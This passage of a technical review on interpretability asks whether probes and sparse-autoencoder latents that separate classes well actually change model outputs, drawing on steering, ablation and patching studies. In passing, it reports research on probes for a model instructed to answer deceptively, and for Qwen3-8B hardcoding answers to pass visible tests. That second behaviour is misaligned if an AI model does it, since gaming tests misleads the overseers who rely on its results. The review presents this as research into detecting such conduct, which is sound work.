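| Surface tokens | Some words are more common in one class | The behaviour without the words, and the words without the behaviour |
| Task format | The classes come from datasets with different layouts | Both classes in the same layout |
| Uncertainty | The model is less sure of its answers in one class | Both classes at the same level of confidence |
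| A readout-only signal | The activations carry a property that the output does not depend on | The same property with different outputs, followed by an edit |

A latent that tracks one of the first three may still affect the output. The contrast set only shows that its name was wrong.

### Words that go with reasoning

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, by Ma, Liang and colleagues, examines latents that separate step-by-step answers from web text. They took each latent's highest activation in each 64-token passage, ranked the latents by the standardised difference between the class means, and kept the top 100. They did this in 22 configurations of model, layer, dataset and ranking score.

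They then tested whether a few words were enough to activate each latent. They found the tokens and short phrases on which it fired most strongly in reasoning text, and inserted a few of them into web text. In the 14 main configurations, this raised the activation of 45 to 90 of the 100 latents by at least 0.2 standard deviations, which is a low threshold. For 23 to 66 of the latents, activation rose by at least 0.8 standard deviations. Ranking by AUC did not avoid the problem, since the inserted tokens activated 95 of the top 100 latents in the one configuration where Ma and colleagues tried it.

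The inserted words did not always account for the whole response. In one configuration, they raised the mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on reasoning text. But the median was 69 with the inserted words and 144 on reasoning text, which suggests that many latents also responded to something other than these words.

A second test covered 248 latents that the inserted tokens had not activated. Gemini 3 Pro, a language model, generated a hypothesis about what activated each latent and had up to ten rounds to find two kinds of counterexample. The first was non-reasoning text that matched the hypothesis and raised the latent's activation above half of its maximum. The second was a paraphrase of reasoning text that left the activation below a twentieth of its maximum. Gemini classified none of the 248 as genuine reasoning latents.

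One latent fired on a passage that multiplied 63 by 400 in two steps and on instructions for wrapping plates separately before a move, but not on a paraphrase about multiplication. That paraphrase described shortcuts in general without working through a calculation, so the latent may have stopped firing because there was no reasoning in it. Some of the "non-reasoning" texts are also debatable. In one, the narrator works out which board belongs at the bottom of a bookshelf by looking for drilled holes. The test therefore shows that none of these latents tracks reasoning independently of wording, but a latent that responds partly to each would also fail it.

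These tests change the input, so they show what activates a latent, not what it does. To test what the latents do, Ma and colleagues steered Gemma-3-12B with three of the top latents, adding twice each latent's maximum activation. On GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9 per cent to 13.6, 20.2 and 33.3 per cent with the three latents respectively. On the 30 problems of a maths competition, it fell from 26.7 per cent to 20.0 and 10.0 per cent with two of the latents and did not change with the third. A fall of 24 points is large, though the paper describes these results as minimal changes or degradations. Without random latents for comparison, it is unclear whether the steering interfered with reasoning or damaged the model more generally.

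Ma and colleagues also suggest why SAEs might capture words more readily than reasoning. SAE training penalises activity, and the penalty is smaller for a signal along one direction than for a signal spread over many. In their simplified model, a penalty of λ reduces the strength along each direction by λ ÷ 2, and anything weaker than that becomes zero. Suppose λ is 0.4 and a cue word has a strength of 1 along a single direction, while the rest of the reasoning signal has the same overall strength but varies randomly over 100 directions. The cue keeps a strength of 0.8. The other directions each have a typical strength of 0.1, so most values fall below the 0.2 cutoff and the SAE retains about 1 per cent of their combined squared strength.

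The model assumes that the cue word is the only part of reasoning that stays the same from one text to the next. If reasoning also had a stable direction of its own, that direction would survive as easily as the cue word.

Some evidence suggests that activations distinguish kinds of reasoning by more than their wording. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses both halves of the contrast set in the table. Cue-free rewrites keep a reasoning relation but remove the phrases that usually signal it, and cue-only rewrites do the reverse. For backtracking, where a text abandons one approach and tries another, a latent from an SAE trained on chunks of text detected 66 per cent of the cue-free passages, while latents from two token-level SAEs detected under 5 per cent. The weakness that Ma and colleagues found may therefore come partly from using SAEs that work one token at a time.

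In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), probes on whole activation vectors identified reasoning operations better than classifiers that used only the text or only the position. When the comparison controlled for similar vocabulary, the activations still tended to group by operation, and did so clearly for five of the eight. Something besides vocabulary therefore separates reasoning text, but neither comparison shows that the model uses the difference.

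### Latents that track a number

Separating features can track a visible symbol associated with a behaviour, just as they can track a phrase. In an informal experiment, a researcher fine-tuned Gemma 4 E4B to adopt the personality specified by a tag in its instructions, which gave a number for each of five traits, such as 0.90 for neuroticism. Several latents at the number's position tracked the neuroticism setting with correlations of up to about 0.9, but steering with them had little or no reliable effect on the model's personality.

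A difference-of-means direction, built from high-trait and low-trait prompts, did change the behaviour. The researcher ranked all latents by how closely they aligned with this direction. The latents that tracked the number had a median rank of 7,695, and none was in the top 32. Latents that distinguished anxious from calm language had a median rank of 70, and 11 were in the top 32.

The second group had an advantage, because the direction came from a similar contrast between prompts. The number latents may also have controlled the trait poorly simply because the model barely acted on the number, in which case tracking it accurately would not help. In a later test with 90 replies, the neuroticism setting had almost no correlation with how neurotic the replies were (−0.015).

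A contrast set could have identified these latents before any steering. It would include prompts with the same numbers in an unrelated setting, such as product ratings, and prompts that describe the personalities only in words. However, latents that detect the relevant prompts can also align with a direction that changes the behaviour. In the researcher's study of refusals, 13 latents were in the top 32 on both measures.

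### Format in reasoning tests and multiple-choice questions

Researchers who compare types of reasoning often take each type from a different benchmark. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) showed the problem with this in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They gave Qwen3-14B 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, which represented deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (inference to the best explanation). A linear probe identified the type with 100 per cent accuracy, but it could have done so by recognising the benchmark.

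Sahoo and colleagues used regression to remove from the activations whatever could be predicted from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5 per cent, which is chance. They conclude that the separation came entirely from format, but their test cannot show this. The benchmark and the reasoning type are the same label, so accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model did represent deduction and induction differently. A better contrast set would use questions that require different kinds of reasoning but have the same layout, subject and vocabulary.

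They also steered the model from one type of reasoning towards another. This corrected its answers to 40.0 per cent of the questions it had previously got wrong, compared with an average of 31.7 per cent for 20 random directions. Five of the random directions did at least as well. The test had at most 15 questions, so it could have missed a moderate effect. More correct answers also would not show that the type of reasoning had changed.

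Multiple-choice errors are easier to study, because the same question can appear in several formats. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, looked for latents that predict wrong answers in two small Gemma 3 models on eight datasets. They wrote every question in three layouts and four answer orders, then measured how strongly each latent depended on four possible artefacts:

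- **Answer letter:** how much of the latent's variation depends on which letter is correct, within versions of the same question and layout.
- **Layout:** how much depends on the prompt template, with the question and answer order fixed.
- **Answer order:** how much the activation varies when only the order changes.
- **Text:** the latent's strongest association with properties such as subject, length and vocabulary.

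A latent's risk was the highest of its four scores, each expressed as a percentile among the latents in that setting. Latents with a risk above 0.80 failed. Because percentiles are relative, many latents would fail even in a network where no latent depended much on format. If the four percentiles were independent, the chance of passing would be 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues applied the same standard to latents chosen by an adapted version of *HalluSAE* (2026), a method for detecting hallucinations. *HalluSAE* presents its latents as evidence that hallucinations are "driven by specific neural mechanisms". Of the 711 latents from the adapted version, 679 (95.5 per cent) failed in every setting where the method had selected them. The percentile rule alone cannot explain this, because it fails at most 80 per cent of all the latents in a setting. These latents were also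 active on a median of 58 per cent of inputs, so they may respond to many properties of a text at once.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues then edited 55 latents that had passed. They had selected these by prediction and also by whether their decoder directions pointed towards the correct letter or the strongest wrong one. They measured the margin, which is the correct letter's score minus that of the strongest wrong letter. The table gives the average absolute change in the margin.

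| Position of the edit | Selected latents | Random active latents |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.158 | 0.135 |
| Answer options | 0.216 | 0.159 |
| Final token | 0.154 | 0.237 |

The selected latents had larger effects at the question and the answer options, but smaller effects at the final token, where the model produces its answer. After adjustment for edit size and other differences, only the larger effect at the answer options remained clear.

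Few edits changed the answer. Of 41,280 edits to the selected latents at the question and the answer options, 35 made a wrong answer correct and 36 made a correct answer wrong. The edits corrected 0.19 per cent of initially wrong answers, compared with 0.06 per cent for random latents. The difference is probably real, but the 35 corrections came from only 14 combinations of latent and prompt, because each combination received five versions of the edit.

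Editing the latents from the adapted HalluSAE method changed the margin at the final token by 1.76 on average, over seven times as much as editing random latents, but did not correct more errors. The latents are therefore causally relevant to the margin, but this does not show that they cause the errors. The direction of an edit's effect also changed between layouts and answer orders, as expected if the latents influence the competition between particular options.

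### Errors and uncertainty

A model makes more mistakes when its uncertainty is high, so a latent that tracks uncertainty will also separate wrong answers from right ones. Nourbakhsh and colleagues could predict the model's uncertainty from SAE latents at the final token better than the margin in favour of the correct answer.

Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, built a contrast set for this problem. They sorted multiple-choice questions by whether the model was right and by how evenly it spread its probability over the four options. They classed the quarter of questions with the most concentrated probabilities as confident and the quarter with the most even probabilities as uncertain.

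Comparing confident wrong answers with confident right answers holds confidence roughly fixed. In Llama-3.1-8B, 255 latents differed only in this comparison ("pure incorrectness" latents), 700 differed only between uncertain and confident right answers ("pure uncertainty" latents), and 102 differed in both comparisons ("confounded" latents).

Setting pure incorrectness latents to zero, one at a time, changed accuracy by an average of only −0.03 percentage points, and Patel and colleagues call them functionally inert. But these latents also predicted errors at close to chance, so both their separation and their effects were weak. The classification may be unstable too. When Patel and colleagues split the questions at median confidence, only 7.5 per cent of the pure incorrectness latents stayed in that category, and most of the others became confounded.

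The confounded latents separated the cases well. Just three of them, in one layer, predicted whether an answer was correct with an AUC of 0.787. The spread of the model's probabilities gave an AUC of 0.805, so the three latents may add little to what the model's confidence already shows.

The confounded latents also affected the output. Patel and colleagues tested them one by one and kept 55 whose removal made the model more confident without lowering its accuracy. Zeroing all 55 together on new questions reduced the entropy of the answers, a measure of uncertainty, from 0.824 to 0.205, whereas zeroing random latents that had passed the same test reduced it only to 0.818. But accuracy rose only from 61.9 to 63.0 per cent. This makes sense if the latents respond to difficult questions, because removing a sign of difficulty does not supply the missing knowledge.

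### Signals that arrive too late

Some latents cannot drive an error because they respond to it. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) studies models that answer questions from supplied documents and sometimes add claims the documents do not support. Some latents fire consistently before the unsupported claim, and editing them could steer what the model wrote. Others fire only during or after the claim, too late to prevent it.

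If a researcher pools activations over the whole answer, latents that activate before the claim and latents that activate only after it can both have a high AUC. Scoring only the tokens before the claim would exclude the second group, though those latents may still influence the sentences that follow.

### What a truth probe reads and what the model uses

A signal can also be present early enough to affect the answer and still have little effect. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined this with a truth probe. They showed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, told it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively, and recorded its activations just before the answer. The probe's direction separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98.

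They ranked the 16,384 latents of an SAE by alignment with the probe and by sensitivity. Alignment is the size of w·d, where w is the probe's direction and d is the latent's decoder direction. Sensitivity is the average size of the gradient of the True/False margin with respect to the latent's activation. The two top-100 lists shared 12 latents, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. The rankings are therefore related, but most of the latents that best match the probe are not among those that most affect the answer when their activations change slightly.

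Tiwari and colleagues then ablated latents and counted how many answers flipped. Ablating a group of 16 latents near the top of both rankings flipped 13 per cent of answers, and ablating a group of 54 flipped 27 per cent. Ablating latents that ranked highly only for the probe flipped about 6 per cent, and ablating random latents flipped about 1 per cent. All the outputs were still valid answers.

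The shared latents had an advantage here, because one of the two criteria was sensitivity of the margin that determines the answer. The 6 per cent effect is small but several times that of random latents, so alignment with the probe carries some information about causal relevance. The gap was also narrower, at 12.2 per cent for shared latents and 8.5 per cent for probe-only latents, when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the latents on half of the statements and ablated them on the other half.

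A further comparison, with 16 latents in each group, makes the result more favourable to probes.

| Latents ablated | Answers flipped (%) |
|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's reading | 17.6 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1 |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1 |
| Largest gradients | 5.4 |
| Random | 0.8 |

The most effective group of latents came from a method that finds a small set whose activations reproduce the probe's reading. The method uses each latent's activation and its alignment with the probe, but no information about the model's answers. Ablating its 16 latents flipped almost as many answers as ablating the probe's whole direction, which flipped 18.1 per cent.

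Alignment and gradient both leave out the activation, so a latent can rank highly on either while contributing little for ablation to remove. An intervention attribution would have accounted for the size of the edit. Larger edits may partly explain the success of ablating the latents with the largest contributions, but edit size does not fully explain the results. Ablating the shared latents flipped twice as many answers as ablating the best-aligned latents, although it removed only 5.7 per cent of the activation vector's length, compared with 13.9 per cent.

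It is less clear what the effective latents represent. They seem to push the model towards answering "True", whether or not that is correct, so ablating them did not make the model more honest. Before the ablation, the model answered "True" to 710 of 800 statements. Ablating 16 shared latents changed 86 of those answers (12 per cent) to "False", but only 4 of the 90 "False" answers to "True". Accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent.

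Comparing statements with the same truth value but different answers would help distinguish latents that track the answer from those that track the truth. Latents whose activations differ between these statements track the answer, while those whose activations differ only between true and false statements track the truth.

Different probes may use different latents to separate the same data. Tiwari and colleagues also trained logistic-regression probes with different penalties on the size of their weights. All were at least 98 per cent accurate on the training data, but the probe with the strongest penalty and the one with no penalty shared only about 4 of their top 30 latents.

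The SAE may also miss most of the information a probe uses. Tiwari and colleagues tried the same analysis on a probe that detects when Qwen3-8B hardcodes answers in its code to pass the visible tests. The SAE's reconstruction kept only 26 per cent of the probe's signal. Ablating the most aligned latents flipped about a third of the probe's predictions when it ran on the reconstruction, but almost none when it ran on the model's actual activations.

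## Does better separation predict a larger effect?

A high AUC doesn't guarantee that an edit will change the output, but separability would still be a useful guide if better separation usually went with larger effects. Most of the evidence on this comes from steering directions, which researchers have compared across behaviours, layers and stages of training.

### Behaviours that are easier to separate

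Braun and colleagues studied 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. Each behaviour came with multiple-choice questions that had one answer matching the behaviour and one that did not. For 250 questions per behaviour, they appended each answer in turn and recorded the activations of layer 13 at the answer token. The steering vector was the difference between the two class means. They added this vector while the model answered 500 other questions, and measured the effect on each:

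effect = (matching answer's score − other answer's score, with steering) − (the same difference without steering)

If steering raises the matching answer's score from 2.0 to 3.5 and the other answer's from 1.0 to 1.2, the difference grows from 1.0 to 2.3, so the effect is 1.3. A negative effect means steering lowered the difference. The effect was negative on about a third of questions overall, and on 3 to 50 per cent of questions for individual behaviours.

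They measured separation by calculating d′ along the steering direction. Behaviours with a higher d′ had larger average effects and fewer reversed cases. In their plots, the mean is −1 for non-matching answers and 1 for matching answers, so the means are always 2 apart and d′ depends only on how widely each class spreads around its mean. For example, d′ is 4 if each class has a standard deviation of 0.5, but only 1 if the standard deviation is 2. The most steerable behaviours had two narrow, separate peaks, while the least steerable had wide peaks that overlapped.

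*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis, reports that d′ had statistically significant rank correlations with both the average effect and the share of reversed cases across the 36 behaviours. For the six most steerable behaviours, average effects were between 2.1 and 3.2, and 9.5 to 22.5 per cent of cases were reversed. For the six least steerable, about half of cases were reversed. The thesis uses the same model and behaviours as the earlier paper, so it is not an independent replication.

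A newer study covers more ground. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, used six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. Their measure of separation is a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖μ‖² ÷ (total variance of the matching class + total variance of the other class)

Here μ is the steering vector. The ratio resembles the square of d′, but it includes the spread in every direction, not only along μ. They defined steerability as the slope of a line relating the average score difference to the steering strength. Treating each combination of dataset and layer as one point, they found a correlation of 0.76 between SNR and steerability. Within individual models, the correlation ranged from 0.69 to 0.82. It was still 0.74 after they controlled for differences between layers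 or, separately, between datasets, although the rank correlation was only 0.56 when they controlled for datasets.

### Why separation and steerability might go together

Part of the correlation may come from the size of the edit. Both studies steered with the class difference at its natural length, so for small edits

steerability ≈ ‖μ‖ × (change in the score difference per unit moved along μ)

The length of μ also appears in the numerator of SNR and of d′. If two behaviours have the same sensitivity and spread, the one with the longer vector will have both higher d′ and higher steerability.

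Braun's results show how such differences arise. For behaviours that were hard to steer, the activation differences between paired answers pointed in conflicting directions and partly cancelled out when averaged into the steering vector. For the most steerable behaviours, the typical difference for a single pair was about twice as long as the steering vector, compared with more than four times as long for the least steerable. The least steerable behaviours therefore received smaller edits at the same steering strength. Steering every behaviour with a vector of the same length would have been a fairer test.

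Bhattarai and Alhanai tested how well length alone predicts steerability on the personality datasets. In the four Qwen and Gemma models, ‖μ‖² correlated with steerability at 0.60 to 0.72. In the two Llama models, it correlated at only −0.03 and 0.12, while the full ratio correlated at 0.70 and 0.65. Edit size may therefore explain much of the result in some models, but not in Llama.

Poor separation can also lead to a poor estimate of the direction. With n independent examples per class, the expected squared length of the estimated vector is

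‖true difference‖² + (total variance of both classes) ÷ n

Suppose the true difference has length 1 and n is 100. If the total variance is 20, noise adds 0.2 to the squared length, and the estimate points mostly in the right direction. If the total variance is 200, noise adds 2, twice as much as the true difference. Bhattarai and Alhanai found this pattern in artificial data with a known true direction. SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the estimated vector's alignment to that direction.

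Estimation error is probably not the only reason poorly separated behaviours are hard to steer. More examples seem unlikely to help with most of Braun's behaviours, since vectors from 150 pairs already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with vectors from 500 pairs. Changing the prompts didn't help much either. Braun built vectors from seven prompt designs, and vectors for the same behaviour often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07. Yet behaviours that were hard to steer with one design tended to be hard to steer with the others. This suggests that steerability depends more on how the model represents the behaviour than on which direction the researcher finds.

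### Fifty behaviours with no correlation

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found no relationship between class separation and steering effect. They steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 towards 50 targets, including personality traits, deception, double spacing, pirates and Marie Curie. They built each target's vector from 100 positive and 100 negative examples. A language model then rated the steered answers from 0 to 100 for how strongly they showed the target. The correlation between class separation and the average rating was −0.045, and the rank correlation was −0.122. With 50 targets, the 95 per cent interval for the first correlation runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, which rules out a correlation as strong as 0.76 in this experiment, but not a weak positive one.

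Their measure of separation was the raw difference between the class means. Dividing that difference by the standard deviation gives d′, which can rank behaviours in the opposite order. For example, a difference of 4 with a standard deviation of 8 gives a d′ of 0.5, while a difference of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a d′ of 4.

This could partly reconcile the studies. In Bhattarai and Alhanai's results for Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was −0.03 for the raw squared difference and 0.70 after dividing by the variance, so omitting that step may matter a lot in this model. But the raw difference still had a rank correlation of 0.49 with steerability there, compared with Bas and Novak's −0.122, so something else must differ between the studies too.

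One possible explanation is that Bas and Novak correlated separation with the rating after steering, not with the change that steering caused. If a model already sounds agreeable, it can get a high rating for agreeableness even when the vector does nothing. Strong steering also damaged the answers. As the strength increased, trait ratings rose and then fell, and average coherence was 49 with steering and about 88 with prompting. At a given strength, a longer vector makes a larger edit, so a behaviour with a large raw difference could get a low rating because the edit was too strong.

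Bas and Novak are also unclear about what they measured. They describe the separation first as a difference in activations and later as a difference in trait expression between the positive and negative examples. If they measured trait expression, we can learn little from the result about separability inside the model.

The variety of targets may also have hidden a relationship. Steering had an average rating of 90.8 on personality traits but 51.4 on public figures, where prompting the same model scored 89.1. Bas and Novak suggest that steering can change a model's manner but cannot supply the facts needed to imitate Marie Curie. Activations for "Marie Curie" prompts could be easy to separate from others without the steered model imitating her any better.

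*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) shows how much such variety can matter. Its predictor is the share of prompts for which the logit lens already gives the correct next word at some layer, so it measures alignment with the output, not separability. Across 24 closely matched pairs of concepts, such as metal and wood, the predictor had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the effect of steering in five models. Across tasks that differed in format and number of possible answers, the correlation was only 0.18. The high correlations were partly due to concepts that scored close to zero on both measures. Without those concepts, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two of the smaller models but stayed above 0.8 in the other three.

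### When every AUC is close to 1

AUC stops changing once the classes no longer overlap, so it cannot predict differences in effect beyond that point. The table assumes normal distributions and 100 examples per class, which form 10,000 pairs.

| d′ | AUC | Expected pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.760 | 2,398 |
| 2 | 0.921 | 786 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 23 |
| 6 | 0.99999 | 0.1 |
| 8 | above 0.9999999 | less than 0.001 |

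Two components with d′ values of 6 and 12 would both usually have an AUC of exactly 1 in such a sample. This is why hundreds of attention heads tied for first place in the formatting experiment by Cai and colleagues. Among components with AUCs between 0.99 and 1, the order may depend on a few pairs of examples.

Braun prefers d′ partly because it continues to rise after the classes stop overlapping. But like AUC, d′ depends only on the activations. It also needs to be measured on new examples, because Braun calculated it on the same 1,000 activations from which two classifiers had learned the directions. Each activation had 4,096 numbers, and with that many dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate 1,000 points even if their labels are random.

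*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) gives the clearest example of saturation. Xun studied Pythia, a family of language models with published snapshots from throughout training, at six sizes from 160 million to 12 billion parameters and at eight points between training steps 1,000 and 143,000. At each point, Xun trained probes to read a target variable in four kinds of task. The probes' AUC was at least 0.990 on development data and at least 0.982 on test data, even at step 1,000. The models' own answers were much worse at first. In the largest model, the AUC of the answer scores rose from 0.524 to 0.909 over training, so a probe could read the target long before the model could use it to answer.

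Xun then added the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, at the layer where the probe read it. The effect e was the average change in the margin between the correct answer's score and the highest other score. To compare it with random directions of the same length at the same place, Xun calculated

z = (e − average effect of random directions) ÷ standard deviation of those effects

In 43 of the 48 combinations of size and training step, z was between −2 and 2. Of the other five, four were below −2, all within the first 2,000 steps, and one was above 2. Chance alone would produce about two results outside this range, so these five are weak evidence of an effect.

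These results show that a component can have an AUC near 1 and no detectable effect. The AUCs varied too little to test whether a higher AUC predicts a larger effect.

The edit was also limited. The largest change in the margin at length 1 was 0.016, more than a hundred times smaller than the average effects for Braun's most steerable behaviours. In the two largest models, random directions typically changed the margin by about 0.03, so the test could easily have missed a small effect. Xun reports that stronger edits had no clear effect either, which suggests that the size of the edit doesn't fully explain the result. The edit's size relative to normal activity also changed during training. In the largest model, it fell from about 26 times the typical activation along the probe's direction at step 1,000 to less than half of it at the end.

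Editing only one place in the model may also have weakened Xun's steering. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering along a probe's weights at one layer changed the activations there, but the change disappeared within a few layers and did not affect the model's behaviour. Steering a range of layers made the change last until the output. Xun also steered along probe weights, which worked less well than differences of class means in Li and colleagues' experiments on truthfulness. In Billa's study, steering with differences of means had some effect on fully trained Pythia models, though it raised the target word's probability by less than 4 percentage points on average. Xun's null results therefore apply to one kind of edit and do not show that Pythia models resist steering in general.

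The experiment gave the same pattern, with smaller differences, when repeated on two sizes of OLMo-2, another model family. Xun rates this replication "weak", the highest rating that the rules set in advance allowed for fewer than three sizes.

Billa found the same ceiling across the layers of Gemma-2-2B. Probes were over 93 per cent accurate at every layer on five kinds of task, but steering in the early layers did nothing. For sequences such as the months of the year, steering at the layer with the most accurate probe raised the target word's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering. For arithmetic, the most accurate probe happened to be at a good layer for steering, and the increases were 0.113 and 0.130. Billa attributes the high accuracy to the activations' 2,304 dimensions, which let a probe separate almost any two groups. But Billa tested the probes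 on examples left out of training, where that advantage disappears. More likely, the probes were accurate because the words in the prompt largely determine the answer and are readable from the first layer.

### From behaviours to components

The positive results compare behaviours, but a researcher who ranks components has already chosen the behaviour and wants to know which part of the model to edit. The correlation between separation and effect can be positive across behaviours and negative across components for a single behaviour, as in this invented example.

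| Behaviour | d′ of component X | Effect of X | d′ of component Y | Effect of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| B | 2.0 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| C | 3.0 | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.2 |

Behaviours with a higher average d′ have larger average effects, and the two averages are perfectly correlated. But within every behaviour, the component with the higher d′ has the smaller effect, so anyone selecting components by d′ would choose the wrong one every time.

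The two comparisons may well differ. Braun and colleagues used the same layer and the same method of finding a direction for every behaviour, so much of the variation came from how consistently the model represented each behaviour. Components within one model also differ in how strongly later layers respond to them, whether other components carry the same signal, and how large their activations are, none of which AUC measures.

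Comparisons between layers for a single behaviour are more relevant to choosing components, and their results are mixed. The correlation that Bhattarai and Alhanai found after controlling for datasets is evidence that separation can help to choose a layer. Billa compared layers in a small Llama model, using a direction that separated harmful from harmless requests. The accuracy of this separation had a rank correlation of 0.945 with the effect of steering on refusals. However, both the accuracy and the effect rose with depth, so anything else that rises with depth would also have predicted the effect.

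*A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) tested speech models with probes that predicted the speaker's sex or age. For sex in Whisper, a transcription model, the rank correlation between a layer's probe accuracy and the benefit of steering at that layer was 0.004. The best probe was at layer index 9, and steering worked best at 23. For age in HuBERT, the correlation was 0.64, and the best layers for probing and steering were adjacent, at 13 and 12.

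The most direct evidence on individual components is Yan and Yao's test of attention heads. Probe rank had almost no correlation with the effect of removing a head, at least among the quarter of heads with the best probes.

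## What evidence does each kind of claim need?

A component with a high AUC might be a good detector, a useful place to edit or part of the mechanism behind a behaviour. These are different claims, and most need evidence that an AUC can't provide. The table orders five claims from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The component detects the behaviour | It separates new examples, including some from other sources |
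| Editing it changes the behaviour | A specified edit changes a specified output on new examples |
| The effect is specific | The edit does more than matched random edits, affects other tasks less and leaves the output coherent |
| The component is necessary | The behaviour fails without it, and not just because the edit put the network in an abnormal state |
| It is the mechanism | It carries the proposed information, later components use that information, and the evidence rules out other explanations |

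A stronger claim does not always include the weaker ones, since a component that never varies can still be necessary.

Researchers often word their claims more strongly than their evidence allows. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the evidence for them. Readers could take about half of the claims to mean more than the evidence supported, often because of verbs such as "encodes", though this does not mean that half of the findings were false.

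### Detecting a behaviour

A claim about detection needs evidence from new examples, but not an intervention. The examples need to be new because selection inflates the scores of the top components. Some should also come from a different source. If a researcher selects a toxicity detector on Wikipedia comments, a high AUC on other Wikipedia comments doesn't show that the detector will work on chat messages.

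A component can be a useful detector even if editing it works badly. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, tried to stop image generators from drawing particular objects, such as horses. For each object, they used SAE latents that were relatively more active on images with the object than on images without it. Existing methods remove the object by multiplying these latents by a negative number. Cassano and colleagues used the latents only to find the patches that contained the object, then replaced the activations there with activations from other patches of the same image.

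They applied both approaches to four sets of SAEs. They used a classifier to check whether the object was gone and a separate model to check for visible artefacts, such as grey blobs.

| SAEs | Object gone, editing latents (%) | Object gone, replacing patches (%) | Artefacts, editing latents (%) | Artefacts, replacing patches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 87.2 | 85.4 | 57.0 | 16.3 |
| SAEmnesia | 94.7 | 91.4 | 49.8 | 15.5 |
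| G-SAE | 78.1 | 94.0 | 43.1 | 22.5 |
| SDXL Turbo SAE | 13.9 | 14.4 | 61.0 | 8.0 |

Replacing patches produced far fewer artefacts than editing latents in every case. The difference was even bigger when human judges rated a smaller set of SAEmnesia images. They found artefacts in 90.7 per cent of images after editing latents and 10.0 per cent after replacing patches.

Editing the latents usually removed the object in three of the four cases, so they had some causal effect. But the edits also damaged the rest of the image. At typical strengths, they pushed between 19 and 84 per cent of activation values outside their normal range. The latents were also imperfect detectors. With SAeUron, replacing only the patches that the latents flagged removed the object 49 per cent of the time, and replacing the neighbouring patches too raised this to 85 per cent.

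### Showing that an edit changes the output

To claim that editing a component changes a behaviour, a researcher has to make the edit. Ablation is the simplest option, but it disrupts everything the component carries. Activation patching is more precise, because it replaces the component's activation with one from a different input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with an example about landmarks:

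1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one.
3. Measure how far the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".

A large shift means the component carries something that differs between the prompts, so the choice of prompts determines what the experiment can detect. If the saved activations came from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum, patching would identify components that track the language instead of the landmark.

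The code is also worth checking, because it may edit the wrong part of the model. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found an existing program that was supposed to ablate single attention heads in GPT-2 but instead zeroed part of the attention block's output after a matrix had already mixed the heads together. The measured effects were almost uncorrelated with those of a correct ablation (0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

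Activation patching requires a separate run for every component and prompt. Attribution patching estimates the effect of a patch by multiplying the gradient by the change in activation. This takes less compute because one backward pass covers every component, but the estimate can be far off when the change is large. Suppose the output is a² and the patch changes the activation a from 1 to 3. The true effect is 9 − 1 = 8, but the gradient at 1 is 2, so the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4.

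Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, correct for this by adding a term for curvature, the rate at which the gradient itself changes:

correction = ½ × curvature × (change in activation)²

In the example, the curvature is 2, so the correction is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, which gives the exact answer. The ratio of the correction to the original estimate also indicates how large the error may be. Here the ratio is 1, so the error may be as large as the estimate. Zhang and Wang propose estimating every effect with little compute, then correcting only the components with a high ratio. On Llama-3.1-8B, a version that splits the patch into five smaller steps reduced the error by up to 82 per cent.

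Another approach is to correct the estimates using a few real patches. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that many components' errors on a given prompt have the same sign. They therefore ran real patches on a small sample of components and added the sample's median error to all the other estimates. With the same computing time, this reduced the average error by up to 26 per cent compared with running all the real patches on the components with the largest estimates.

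Attribution patching can also fail badly. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports no significant correlation (0.089) between its results and those of activation patching in π0.5, a robot-control model. *AtP* (2024) identifies two ways the method can miss important components. If a head's attention is already concentrated on one token, the gradient may be close to zero even though a full patch would redirect the attention. Large positive and negative effects can also cancel out. Attribution is therefore useful for deciding which components to test, but only a real intervention can support a claim about an effect.

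### When a reproducible ranking is wrong

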